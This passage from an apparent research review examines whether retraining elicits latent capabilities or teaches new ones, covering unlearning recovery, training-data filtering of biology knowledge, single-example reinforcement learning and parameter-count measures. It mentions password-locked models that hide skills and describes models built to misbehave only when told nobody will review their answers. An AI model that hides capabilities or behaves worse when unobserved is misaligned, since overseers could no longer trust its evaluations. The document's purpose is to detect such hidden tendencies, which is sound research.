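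Both accuracies are for the facts left out of the retraining. The original model goes through the retraining too, so both models get the same practice with the question format. For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as the unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%.

The recovery rate slightly overstates recovery because it does not correct for guessing. Guessing on four-option questions scores 25% on average. If the original model scores 75%, a model that only guesses has a recovery rate of 33%, and a model with a recovery rate of 88% scores 66%. The second model's margin over guessing is still 82% of the original model's.

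A more serious worry is that the questions may share a cue to the right answer even when the facts are independent. One question set came from WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that choosing the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. A model could pick up that habit from the retraining questions and apply it to the others, which would be new learning. This objection doesn't apply to the questions about dates, because every option is a year. Recovery was high on those too, so the main conclusion stands.

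### Invented birthdays

To ensure the facts were independent, Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned the model on randomly generated names and birth years. The same model before that fine-tuning served as a control learner, since it couldn't have known the birth years. After retraining on four-fifths of them, the control got at most 31.2% of the rest right. Guessing gives 25%, with a standard error of about 2.4 points for a test of this size. The 31.2% was the best result from six learning rates and six stopping points, so luck could account for most of the difference.

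They also built a model that certainly still had the knowledge after unlearning. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right, then froze those layers and ran the unlearning on the second half. Accuracy on the targeted birthdays fell to 35%, while accuracy on other invented birthdays was 82%. Retraining on some of the targeted birthdays quickly brought accuracy on the rest back to 83%. The test was therefore correct both for a model without the knowledge and for one that had it but no longer showed it.

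The results were different when Deeb and Roger ran the unlearning on all the layers. The birthdays came back after RMU, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35%. Guessing alone would produce a rate of about 25% if the model had known nearly all the birthdays beforehand, so very little came back. The unlearning may have removed the birthdays, or hidden them too well for this test. They suspect that what a model learns in a short fine-tuning stage is superficial and easy to reverse. This is another reason for caution about password-locked models, whose builders also add the lock in a short final stage.

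An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite result for the birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger found that a few names appeared more than once with different birth years. When they replaced the duplicates, most of the recovery under those two methods disappeared. Even randomly generated facts can be connected in ways the experimenter did not intend.

The design can also miss knowledge. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts would not bring back the others. Deeb and Roger also point out that the design works for facts but not for most skills, because nobody can divide a skill such as programming into parts that don't help a network learn the other parts. To test for a skill, the experimenter has to rely on how fast the network learns it, judged against a good comparison.

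### Stories with a twist

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, by Samyak Jain, Robert Kirk and colleagues, makes such a comparison for a skill. They trained small language models to write children's stories with requested features, such as foreshadowing or a twist. They used three fine-tuning recipes to stop the models from writing twists, then retrained them to write twists again. The control was a model whose original training contained no stories with twists. The table gives the share of stories with a twist at the larger of two learning rates, as judged by a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the purpose.

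| Earlier training | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists learned, then suppressed by filtering | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Twists learned, then suppressed by filtering and randomization | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists learned, then suppressed by filtering and "mix and match" | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| No twists in the original training | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

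The second and last rows give the fairest comparison because both models started at 12%. The model that had once learned twists was ahead after 30 and 300 steps, but the control model had caught up by 3,000. An experimenter who tested only at 3,000 steps would have wrongly concluded that the control model had the skill before retraining.

The figures are rough. Nearly all are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each may be based on only about 16 stories. If so, the gap between 56% and 31% could be chance, and so could the drop from 88% to 50% in the third row. The agreement between the rows is stronger evidence than any one figure. The loss curves show the same pattern, since the models that had learned twists reached a low loss within 30 to 300 steps and the comparison models never got as low.

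The paper also looked at what had changed inside the networks, using a simpler task. The experimenters trained a network to count how often certain letters occur in a string, then fine-tuned it to count only the letter b, on strings that often contained exactly one more b than a. A network can do well on such strings by counting a's as before and adding one. After fine-tuning with a small learning rate, the network could no longer report the number of a's, but removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of this ability. A simple formula could also still recover the number of a's from the network's internal activity. Both checks suggest that the old skill remained and that fine-tuning had made only a small, local change, and neither check depends on how fast the network relearns.

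Relearning speed distinguished the cases less clearly. If the original training had included many examples of counting b's, the network was counting a's well again after 100 to 1,000 steps. If it had included very few, recovery took about 3,000 steps, while a comparison network that had started out counting b's needed about 4,500 steps and a larger learning rate. A gap that small would be hard to interpret without the comparison. Fine-tuning also does not always leave the old skill intact. With a larger learning rate and no shortcut in the strings, it changed the network's internal workings more deeply.

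### Biology left out from the start

Removing material from a finished model leaves some doubt about whether it is gone. O'Brien and colleagues left it out from the start. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove documents on biology that someone could misuse. The strictest filter removed about 8% of all documents. The filtered models did as well on unrelated subjects as one trained on ordinary data. A filtered model is a nearly ideal control learner because it has the same design and amount of training and lacks only the removed material, though the filter may have missed some.

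The researchers then retrained the models on scientific text about the missing subject, for up to 10,000 gradient steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models remained substantially resistant to learning it throughout. By contrast, when developers try to suppress dangerous knowledge in a finished model, several hundred steps of retraining or fewer usually undo the suppression. Teaching the missing material by this method takes at least 10,000 steps, though O'Brien and colleagues think other methods would probably work better.

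Still, 300 million fragments are only about one two-thousandth of the original training data, far below the one percent that the Codex definition allows.

In the comparison most useful for the retraining test, O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on ordinary encyclopedia text that contained no biology. Models that had learned the biology and then had it suppressed by circuit-breaking quickly began to answer the biology questions again. Scores did not change for models whose original training data had been filtered to remove the biology. The encyclopedia text could not have taught the suppressed models the answers, so they must have had them already.

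Some retraining raised scores without teaching the facts. O'Brien and colleagues had another language model rewrite the biology papers to make them wrong, hoping that false information would protect the filtered models further. Training on the false papers often raised the models' scores instead. The researchers suspect that the training made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit shortcuts in the questions. If so, some of the gain from retraining on accurate papers could have the same cause.

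The filtered models also answered well when the prompt included a passage with the answer in it. They lacked the facts but could read and use a biology text, so it would be misleading to say simply that they already had the skill or that they lacked it.

Filtering has worked less well for tendencies than for facts. Two other groups removed toxic and other harmful text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behavior. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of these models and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to go along with a harmful request, whereas a scientific fact comes from a small number of documents. If so, a model can quickly acquire a tendency that its training data hardly contained, and quick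 learning is much weaker evidence of an existing tendency than of existing knowledge.

### Facts that are new to a finished model

Training a model from scratch costs too much for most experimenters, but they can look for facts that an existing model lacks. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, asked Google's PaLM 2-S simple factual questions, such as who founded a certain organization. They collected 170 answers to each question, using ten sets of worked examples in the prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, which was the case for 36% of the questions.

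They then fine-tuned the model on a mixture of half known and half unknown facts. It did best on new questions after 5 to 10 passes through the mixture, when it had learned most of the known facts but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned all of both kinds. The retraining test depends on this difference in speed, but the difference is one of degree, and some of it may have other causes. For example, unknown facts probably involve more obscure names, which could make them harder to learn.

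Gekhman and colleagues also tested the model on facts that were not in the retraining set. The next table shows the percentage of these facts it got right after retraining either on unknown facts only or on facts it had sometimes got right before. "Best point" means the stopping point with the best score on a separate set of questions.

| Test facts, by the model's answers before retraining | Unknown facts, best point | Unknown facts, 50 passes | Sometimes-right facts, best point | Sometimes-right facts, 50 passes |
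|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-choice answer always right | 95.6 | 55.8 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| First-choice answer sometimes right | 52.9 | 36.6 | 69.9 | 68.2 |
| Right only in random samples | 6.5 | 12.2 | 12.1 | 12.9 |
| Never right | 0.6 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The bottom row complements Deeb and Roger's result. However long the retraining lasted, and whichever of these facts it used, the model got almost none of the unknown test facts right. Some of them might have been latent in the model without any of the prompts eliciting them, but if many had been, retraining on other facts should have made the model get more of them right.

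The top row shows that long retraining can damage what a model already knows. After 50 passes through unknown facts, the model recalled only 55.8% of the facts it had always got right before. More retraining normally means fewer misses, but here the test would have missed much of what the model had known. Retraining on facts the model half knew did only slight damage. It also brought out more of the model's shakier knowledge, 69.9% against 52.9% with unknown facts, so an experimenter who retrains on unfamiliar material may underestimate what the model knows.

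Gekhman and colleagues used only one model, but *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports the same pattern in later experiments. Fine-tuning on new individuals rapidly damaged what a model knew about earlier ones, while the model learned about the new ones more slowly. Mixing some of the old facts into the fine-tuning data only partly prevented the damage.

### Retraining only the last layer

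A network can also learn something in its original training and never use it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied networks that had to tell land birds from waterbirds in pictures. In 95% of the training pictures, the background matched the bird, with waterbirds on water and land birds on land. The networks came to rely on the background, and their accuracy was much lower when it didn't match the bird.

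Most layers of such an image classifier turn the picture into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer adds up the features with different weights to decide on an answer. Kirichenko and colleagues left the features unchanged and trained a new last layer on a small set of pictures in which every combination of bird and background was equally common. Accuracy on the hardest combination rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. On photographs of faces, where the task was to recognize blond hair and few of the blond people were men, accuracy on the hardest combination rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

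Training only the new last layer limits what the network can learn. The bird classifier has about 25 million parameters, and only a few thousand of them are in that layer. Retraining it can give more weight to existing features, but it can't make the earlier layers detect anything new. A large gain from such a small change is therefore good evidence that the features already contained the information.

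Another test required no retraining. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on pictures in which the background always matched the bird. Its accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was 38.4%, but rose to 94% when they replaced the background with plain gray. The network could recognize the birds, but the background had outweighed them in its decisions. Its earlier training on ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs, helps to explain why it could recognize them.

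To find out what a network learns without that head start, they trained others from scratch on pictures whose top half was a handwritten 0 or 1 and whose bottom half was harder to classify. In one version, both halves always indicated the same answer during training, so the network never needed the bottom half. When the halves later disagreed, it answered according to the top half and got none of the hardest cases right. Yet when the bottom half was another digit or a piece of clothing, a new last layer could classify it with high accuracy. Even an untrained network passes on some information about a picture, so they compared the result with an additional baseline and concluded that the network had learned something non-trivial about the bottom half.

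The exception was a bottom half that showed a car or a truck, which is much harder to classify than a digit. When the two halves always agreed in training, the new last layer could not make good use of the bottom half. It could once 1% of the training pictures had halves that disagreed. The CoinRun agent's training resembles the case where the halves always agreed, because running right always led to the coin and is much simpler than looking for it. This fits Trinh and colleagues' conclusion about the agent.

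Failure after retraining the last layer is weaker evidence than success. A network trained on ordinary photographs classified objects mainly by texture, and went by shape in only 21.4% of cases where the two conflicted. A new last layer raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on suitable pictures raised it to 81.4%. The features may contain shape information in a form that a single layer can't extract, or the full training may have taught the network to detect shapes better.

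Later work has qualified the claim that retraining the last layer is enough. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried the method on medical data and found that it could improve accuracy on the worst-served group, but the retrained network was still susceptible to misleading cues. Kirichenko and colleagues themselves cite a study which found that the layers to retrain depend on how the data has changed.

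### Agents trained to learn fast

Some researchers train networks specifically to learn new tasks from very little data. In 2017, Finn and colleagues introduced the best-known method, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), which looks for a good set of starting parameters. For each practice task, the training program copies the starting parameters θ and gives the copy a few gradient steps on a handful of examples, which turn θ into θ_task. It then measures how well each copy does on further examples of its own task, adds up the losses, and moves the starting parameters in the direction that would have made the total lower:

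θ_new = θ − η ∇ Σ L_task(θ_task)

Here η is again the learning rate, and L_task is the loss on the further examples. After many rounds, the network can adapt to a new task in a few steps.

Such an agent may pick up a behavior quickly because its starting parameters let a few training steps change its internal workings a great deal. It would then have learned the behavior during retraining, and its speed would be no evidence of an existing skill. Alternatively, its features may already have suited the new task, so that retraining only put them to use. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) tried to find out which explanation was correct.

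Raghu and colleagues trained a network with MAML to sort pictures into five kinds of object that it had not seen before. After adapting to one example of each kind, it got 46.9% right, where guessing would give 20%. When they froze every layer except the last during adaptation, it still got 46.3%. With five examples of each kind, freezing those layers lowered accuracy only from 63.1% to 61.0%. The last layer has to change because an output that stands for "dog" in one task may stand for "airplane" in the next. Even without freezing, the activity of the earlier layers was almost the same before and after adaptation, so they concluded that the network mainly reuses features it has already learned.

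They also trained agents by reinforcement learning and let only the last layer adapt, both during training and afterwards. On three tasks, these agents did about as well as, or better than, agents that adapted every layer. In one task, a simulated robot had to run in whichever direction earned a reward. Agents that adapted only the last layer averaged 363 points, compared with 170 for agents that adapted every layer.

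Feature reuse is stronger evidence of an existing skill in some of these cases than in others. The running robot is a very clear case of elicitation, because it had practiced both directions in training and a few steps of retraining only had to select the rewarded one. The picture task is less clear-cut. Raghu and colleagues found that they could remove the network's last layer and still classify new pictures by finding the labeled example with the most similar features. The network could therefore already distinguish the five kinds to some extent, although its earlier training could not have taught it which label belonged to which kind.

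The finding also depends on how far the new task is from the practice tasks. *Meta-ticket* (2022) discusses BOIL, a later method that adapts the earlier layers and keeps the last one fixed. BOIL did better than both MAML and the version that adapts only the last layer when the test pictures came from a different dataset than the training pictures. Changing the features can therefore help on unfamiliar material, and some of the fast learning may be real learning. A control learner for such an agent has to lack the skill but be equally good at learning, because a slower learner would make the agent's speed look like evidence of a skill it never had.

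## Reasoning gains from very little reinforcement learning

Ordinary language models, in which nobody has planted or removed a skill, can improve sharply at mathematics after reinforcement learning on a single problem. Researchers disagree about whether the training brings out reasoning the models could already do or teaches them something new. The method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), uses a program to reward the model when its final answer matches the answer key, without ever showing it a worked solution.

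### A problem about a sail

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model. Training on one geometry problem about a circle raised its score on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached after training on 1,209 problems. Its average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7% after training on the one problem.

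A problem about wind pressure on a sail worked nearly as well. Its last step is finding the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7. The untrained model usually got the earlier steps right and gave 12.7 in 57.8% of 128 attempts. The answer key had 12.8, so the training rewarded a slightly wrong answer that the model had given only 6.3% of the time. Yet the model's score rose from 24.2% to 79.0% on number theory and from 39.0% to 56.1% on geometry. Learning to answer 12.8 can't have taught it number theory. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem also improves performance in physics, chemistry and biology.

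Training on one problem can still take a long time. Each training step used 1,024 attempts, and the model trained on the sail problem did best on MATH500 after 1,860 steps, or about 1.9 million attempts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that using one problem saves no computation and may require more. But the gain can also come early. With another problem, the model reached 64.0% after only 20 steps, or about 20,000 attempts.

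They chose the stopping points by test score, which exaggerates the gains, as it did in the UK audit. But the standard error on 500 questions is only about 2 points, so this choice can explain very little of a 37-point gain.

### Finishing the answer

Much of the improvement did not depend on rewarding correct answers. The table shows what several treatments did for the same small model.

| Treatment | Score on MATH500 |
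|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| The sail problem in the prompt, with the model's own solution | 59.0% |
| 20 training steps that encouraged varied output, with no reward | 63.4% |
| Reward for putting any answer in a box | 65.4% |
| Reward for the listed answer to the sail problem | 72.8% |
| Reward for correct answers to 1,209 problems | 73.6% |

The prompt included an instruction to put the final answer in a box, which the untrained model followed in only 60% of its responses. Rewarding the model for using the box, whether or not the answer was correct, produced a gain 80% as large as the gain from training on the sail problem.

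Before training on the sail problem, the model often failed to reach an answer because about 40% of its responses ended in repetition. Wang and colleagues also had another model check whether the correct answer appeared anywhere in each response. By that count, the score was 35.8% before training and 74.6% afterwards, almost the same as the official scores, so the low initial score wasn't due to correct answers written outside the box. Training the model to finish its answers doesn't teach it mathematics, although a model that often fails to finish is hardly reliable.

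Putting the sail problem and a solution in the prompt of a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, raised its MATH500 score from 51.0% to 75.4%. Training on the problem raised it to 79.2%, so the prompt produced most of the gain from training. One solution about a sail can't supply the skill to solve 500 other problems, so the model already had most of that skill under the prompt-based definition of Greenblatt and colleagues.

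The small model gained 7 points more when rewarded for the listed answer than when rewarded for any boxed answer. This difference is the least explained part of its gain. It could come from learning, or from reasoning habits that a reward for format doesn't strengthen.

### Rewards decided by a coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that depended little or not at all on whether its answers were correct. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of the same 500 problems.

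| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| The correct answer to a single problem | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer that the model tended to give | 24.1 |
| Nothing: each response had a 50% chance of a reward | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The random rewards are the most useful case for the retraining test, because they carry no information about mathematics. The rat in the maze could at least learn from the food that it had reached the right place. Random rewards could not have taught the model to solve problems, so the 21-point gain must have come from something it could already do.

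Random rewards can change a model because the training program limits how far each update can change the probability of a text fragment, a precaution called clipping. Without this limit, the pushes toward better-rewarded attempts and away from the others should cancel out. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. If a fragment has a probability of 0.9, the limit stops downward pushes at 0.72 but never stops upward pushes, because the upper limit would be 1.08 and a probability cannot exceed 1. On balance, the training strengthens whatever the model already tends to write. When Shao and colleagues removed the limit, random rewards no longer reliably helped, and the results varied by chance from run to run.

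This model already tended to write code. In 65.0% of its answers, it wrote a short Python program and then made up the output, since it had no way to run the program. It was right 60.9% of the time when it did this and 28.0% of the time when it reasoned only in words. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Making the model start with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without retraining. A later post by the same team, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, describes a prompt irrelevant to the task that raised the score by 19.4 points, nearly as much as the random rewards did.

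The model was capable of better mathematics than its ordinary score showed, but there is no sign that a lack of motivation had held it back. The random rewards gave it no reason to try harder. The training strengthened the more common of its two habits, which also happened to be the more accurate.

### Models that did not respond

These results depend heavily on the model. Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models, including several from the Llama and OLMo families. Random and incorrect rewards almost never helped the Llama and OLMo models, and some of these models got worse. The two OLMo models improved significantly only when correct answers earned the reward. Training on one problem also often failed outside the Qwen family. Wang and colleagues found that it raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score only from 40.8% to 45.8%, though training on 1,209 problems did no better.

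A gain from random rewards is good evidence of a latent skill, but some models' failure to respond is only weak evidence that they had none. Random rewards strengthen a model's common habits, including bad ones. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98.0% of its answers and was right only 21.0% of the time when it did, against 40.0% when it used words. Rewarding it for boxed answers lowered its score, but rewarding it for boxed answers without code raised its score by 8.9 points.

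Shao and colleagues revised their paper in February 2026 and now say that gains from random rewards on Qwen models "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". That is consistent with elicitation, but it is also a strong reason not to treat a gain on a Qwen model as proof that a training method works. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related complaint about several papers, including Shao and colleagues'. They argue that a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason better should at least beat the original model when the original is given a few worked examples in its prompt.

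### Reasoning or remembered answers

Alternatively, the Qwen models may have seen the test problems during their original training, and the retraining may have helped them recall the answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this field to such contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that uninformative rewards activate shortcuts based on memory. Part of the latter's evidence comes from questions that the model got wrong before the retraining and right afterwards, which the paper assumes were leaked. That assumption is risky because a model that had recovered a real skill would also start to get such questions right.

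*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead concludes that random rewards with clipping mainly change how varied the model's output is. The paper's training problems do not appear in the published list of sources for Qwen2.5-Math, but that doesn't show that the test problems were new to the model.

Some of what the random rewards brought out may have been memory of particular problems. The best evidence for this in Shao and colleagues' own results comes from AIME, an American school competition. On the 2024 problems, random rewards raised the larger Qwen model's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. The 2025 problems appeared after the models' training data ended. On those, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The figures are noisy because there are only 30 questions a year, and the two years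 may differ in difficulty.

Either way, the knowledge was in the model before the retraining, so "latent" is accurate. But remembering an answer is a much narrower skill than reasoning, so a test of reasoning needs problems written after the model's training data was collected.

### Many attempts instead of one

If reinforcement learning only brings out what a model can already do, the model should solve the same problems without it when given enough attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem in 0.5% of independent attempts has about a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

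With one attempt at each problem, models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families did better after reinforcement learning than before it. The comparison covered six sets of mathematics problems as well as programming and visual tasks. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up with the trained versions and then overtook them. On a set called Minerva, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

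Both results can be true. Suppose an untrained model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time, while the trained version always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the untrained model averages 5% and the trained one 60%. With 256 attempts, the untrained model solves nearly all 100, while the trained one still solves 60. Yue and colleagues saw a milder form of this during training. Accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt, while the share solved in 256 attempts fell.

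They also found that the untrained model could solve nearly every AIME 2024 problem that the trained model could. For two problems, they checked the probability the untrained model gave to the trained model's solutions, and found that these were among the kinds of solution it was most likely to write.

Pass@k is a useful test because it can also show that training gave a model abilities it lacked before. When developers fine-tuned a Qwen model on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, the new model did better than the original at every number of attempts. Training on those solutions apparently added something that reinforcement learning had not.

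### Lucky guesses

A mathematics problem usually counts as solved if the final answer is right, and with enough attempts a model can guess it by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picks one at random has a 0.1% chance of being right on a single attempt, a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024. A model that can narrow the answer to 20 plausible values and then guesses among them is almost certain to be right at least once in 256 attempts.

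To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The untrained model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and for 5 of 6 on AIME 2024, excluding one ambiguous case. So luck does not explain most of the successes they checked, although six problems are very few and guessing matters most on hard problems. Guessing is less of a concern in programming, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance, and the untrained models overtook the trained ones there too.

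### Whether one success in 200 is a skill

Harding and Sharadin require reliable success, so by their standard a model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts doesn't have the ability to solve it. Under a looser definition that counts anything the model can produce, it would have nearly every ability, since even random typing would eventually produce a proof. Yue and colleagues concede this point but reply that 128 or 1,024 attempts are well within practical limits.

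Rare success can also hide a weakness that training corrects. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. It then completes the solution about 0.6% of the time, which gives it a 79% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it completes the solution 60% of the time. Pass@k would suggest that the model could solve the problem all along, but its error rate per step has fallen from 40% to 5%, so it seems fair to say that it has learned something.

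The result also depends on the length of the task. With the same 60% accuracy per step, the model would solve a twenty-step problem about once in 27,000 attempts, so it would probably fail in all 256. Pass@k would count the skill as present for the short problem and absent for the long one, although the model is equally good at each step of both.

A model can be useful even if it rarely succeeds, provided the user can check answers automatically, as with a program and its tests. That user can run the model 256 times and keep the one success, but the model is of very little use to someone who can't recognize a correct answer. A developer who wants to know whether outsiders could misuse a model should therefore take rare successes seriously, at least on tasks where success is easy to check. Rare successes are much weaker evidence that the model could have succeeded whenever it tried, and so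 that it was holding back.

### Longer training and new combinations

The evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model new skills comes mostly from longer or more carefully arranged training. Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would eventually let a model solve problems that the original model could not. In *ProRL*, also from 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported that it can. They trained a model for a long time on a wide mix of tasks and periodically reset the reference model, which is the version the model is penalized for drifting away from. The trained model solved some problems that the original failed on in every attempt. Resetting helps explain how this could happen, because a model that has already had some training may be able to learn behaviors that the original could not.

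Lifan Yuan and colleagues studied combinations of skills in the same year, using invented operations on strings of letters so that the model couldn't have seen them before. They first taught a model the single operations. Reinforcement learning on pairs of operations then taught it to apply one after the other, and it could also handle longer chains than it had practiced. This is the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a new skill rather than bring out an existing one, because the experimenters knew what the model had learned beforehand.

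Easier problems can also help a model learn to solve harder ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that training on a planned sequence of problems can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base version, much as networks with five arms helped Prakash and Buvanesh's model solve those with ten.

Other work suggests that even when a model does learn from training, it may not learn the skill the experimenter has in mind. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, trained models on two puzzles, scheduling activities and finding the longest increasing sequence in a list of numbers. Scores improved, but often because the training reinforced superficial rules of thumb rather than a new way of reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that the training changes which outputs a model produces without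 reshaping how it represents arithmetic errors internally. The subtitle of *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make", suggests a middle position.

None of this directly contradicts the one-problem results, because prolonged training can teach a model new skills even if the first 20 steps mostly bring out skills it already had.

### What a model can reach

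In May 2026, Li and Liu tried to clarify the dispute by defining a model's accessible support as the set of behaviors it can practically produce within given limits. They count training as elicitation if it only makes behaviors in this set more frequent, and as creation if it adds to the set. Without such limits, nearly every behavior would count as accessible.

They describe four situations:

- The model already produces the behavior under ordinary sampling, and training makes it more dependable.
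- The behavior is rare but appears in a large number of attempts, and training makes it common.
- The behavior depends on a series of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling seldom completes, so the model needs help such as search, tools or rewards for partial progress.
- The model gives the behavior no probability at all, and training has nothing to work with unless it brings in new information.

The one-problem gains fit the first two descriptions fairly well. The untrained model already solved the sail problem in more than half of its attempts, and most of the other problems in Yue and colleagues' tests were solved within a few hundred attempts. Prolonged training with resets is harder to classify, but it may fit the third description.

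The account also improves on the usual view that supervised fine-tuning copies behavior while reinforcement learning discovers it. Li and Liu point out that an experimenter could collect the untrained model's rare successes and fine-tune the model on them. If this worked as well as reinforcement learning, the advantage of rewards would be in finding the good attempts. Li and Liu accept that reinforcement learning can create capabilities, but attribute this to what accompanies the training, such as search or interaction with an environment.

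Accessible support is difficult to measure, however. Li and Liu present it as a diagnostic concept with no unique estimator, and they report no experiments. It depends on the number of attempts, the sampling method and the scoring method, so two experimenters who allow different numbers of attempts could disagree about whether training had created anything new in the same model. The boundary between the second and third situations is especially unclear. The ten-step solution above would be a rare success and the twenty-step one might need help, though they differ only in length.

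Their definition also allows a limited amount of optimization. If that includes a little training, the invented language of 40 words counts as accessible before anyone taught it, as it does under the Codex definition. An experimenter can avoid this by counting only what the model produces with its parameters unchanged.

The formula behind their account is also less restrictive than it looks, because it keeps a trained model close to the original only when the penalty for drifting is strong. Wang and colleagues set this penalty, β in the formula, to 0.001, so a one-point difference in reward would shift the log odds by 1,000, enough to make practically any response dominant. Yue and colleagues usually left the penalty out of their own training runs. Such training stays near the model's existing behavior mostly because it can reward only the attempts the model makes, and those attempts change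 as the training goes on.

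## Measuring how much the retraining added

The model that Wang and colleagues trained on the sail problem saw one example and made about 1.9 million attempts at it, so its retraining was very small if measured in examples but very large if measured in attempts. Neither count measures how much the training added to the model. Researchers have tried three other measures in place of speed: the number of parameters that have to change, the number of bits the model takes from its examples, and the length of the shortest program that gets the model to do the task.

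### A hundred parameters out of billions

An experimenter can limit what retraining adds by freezing nearly all of the network. Donoway, Joren and colleagues did this in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025). They chose some parameters at random, fine-tuned only those, and compared the result with that of fine-tuning every parameter.

Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap between the score before training and the score after full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The pattern held across task formats, subjects, model sizes and model families. These parameter counts are upper bounds, because fewer parameters might recover as much if they were chosen better.

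A logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again, fits the relation between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered. For example, if the curve is logistic in the logarithm of the number of parameters, and 100 parameters recover half the gap and 10,000 recover 95%, then 10 parameters recover 19% and 1,000 recover 81%.

At the usual 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 1,600 bits, as much as 200 characters of plain text. A note that short could tell a good student what kind of answer an examiner wants, but it could hardly teach the student the subject. If so few parameters recover half the gap on a demanding task, the frozen network must have supplied most of the skill. But the paper rightly calls its result only "a potential route" to distinguishing elicitation from teaching.

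The recovered share depends on the reference point. If a model scores 20% before training, 40% with 100 trained parameters and 60% after full fine-tuning, the recovered share is 50%, because the 100 parameters give half the gain of full fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning can teach new skills as well as elicit existing ones, so the remaining 20 points may come from a latent skill that is harder to bring out, or from something the model didn't know before training.

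A model might learn something completely new even if only a few hundred parameters are trained. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimate that language models can store 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. If each of the 40 words in the invented language means one of 10,000 common English words, specifying each meaning takes 13.3 bits, and the whole list takes about 530. At 2 bits each, about 270 parameters could hold the list, though a random selection of parameters in a finished network may well hold less.

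The right number of parameters to train also depends on the behavior. Kane and colleagues built five pairs of models from Qwen3-8B. One model in each pair misbehaved, for example by failing to mention an obvious danger, only when its instructions said that nobody would review its answers. The other always behaved well. Ten kinds of prompting attack did not distinguish the two models, but fine-tuning both on 450 examples of the bad behavior did, because the model with the hidden tendency learned it sooner. For most behaviors, the difference was greatest when 3% to 10% of the parameters could change. For stopping partway through a list of tasks, it was greatest at 10% to 50%. The test could not separate the models when so few parameters could change that neither learned the behavior, or so many that both did.

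### Bits taken from the examples

Excess description length (EDL) measures the information that retraining added, rather than the capacity available to hold it. Donoway and colleagues define it in terms of the losses that a training program already records.

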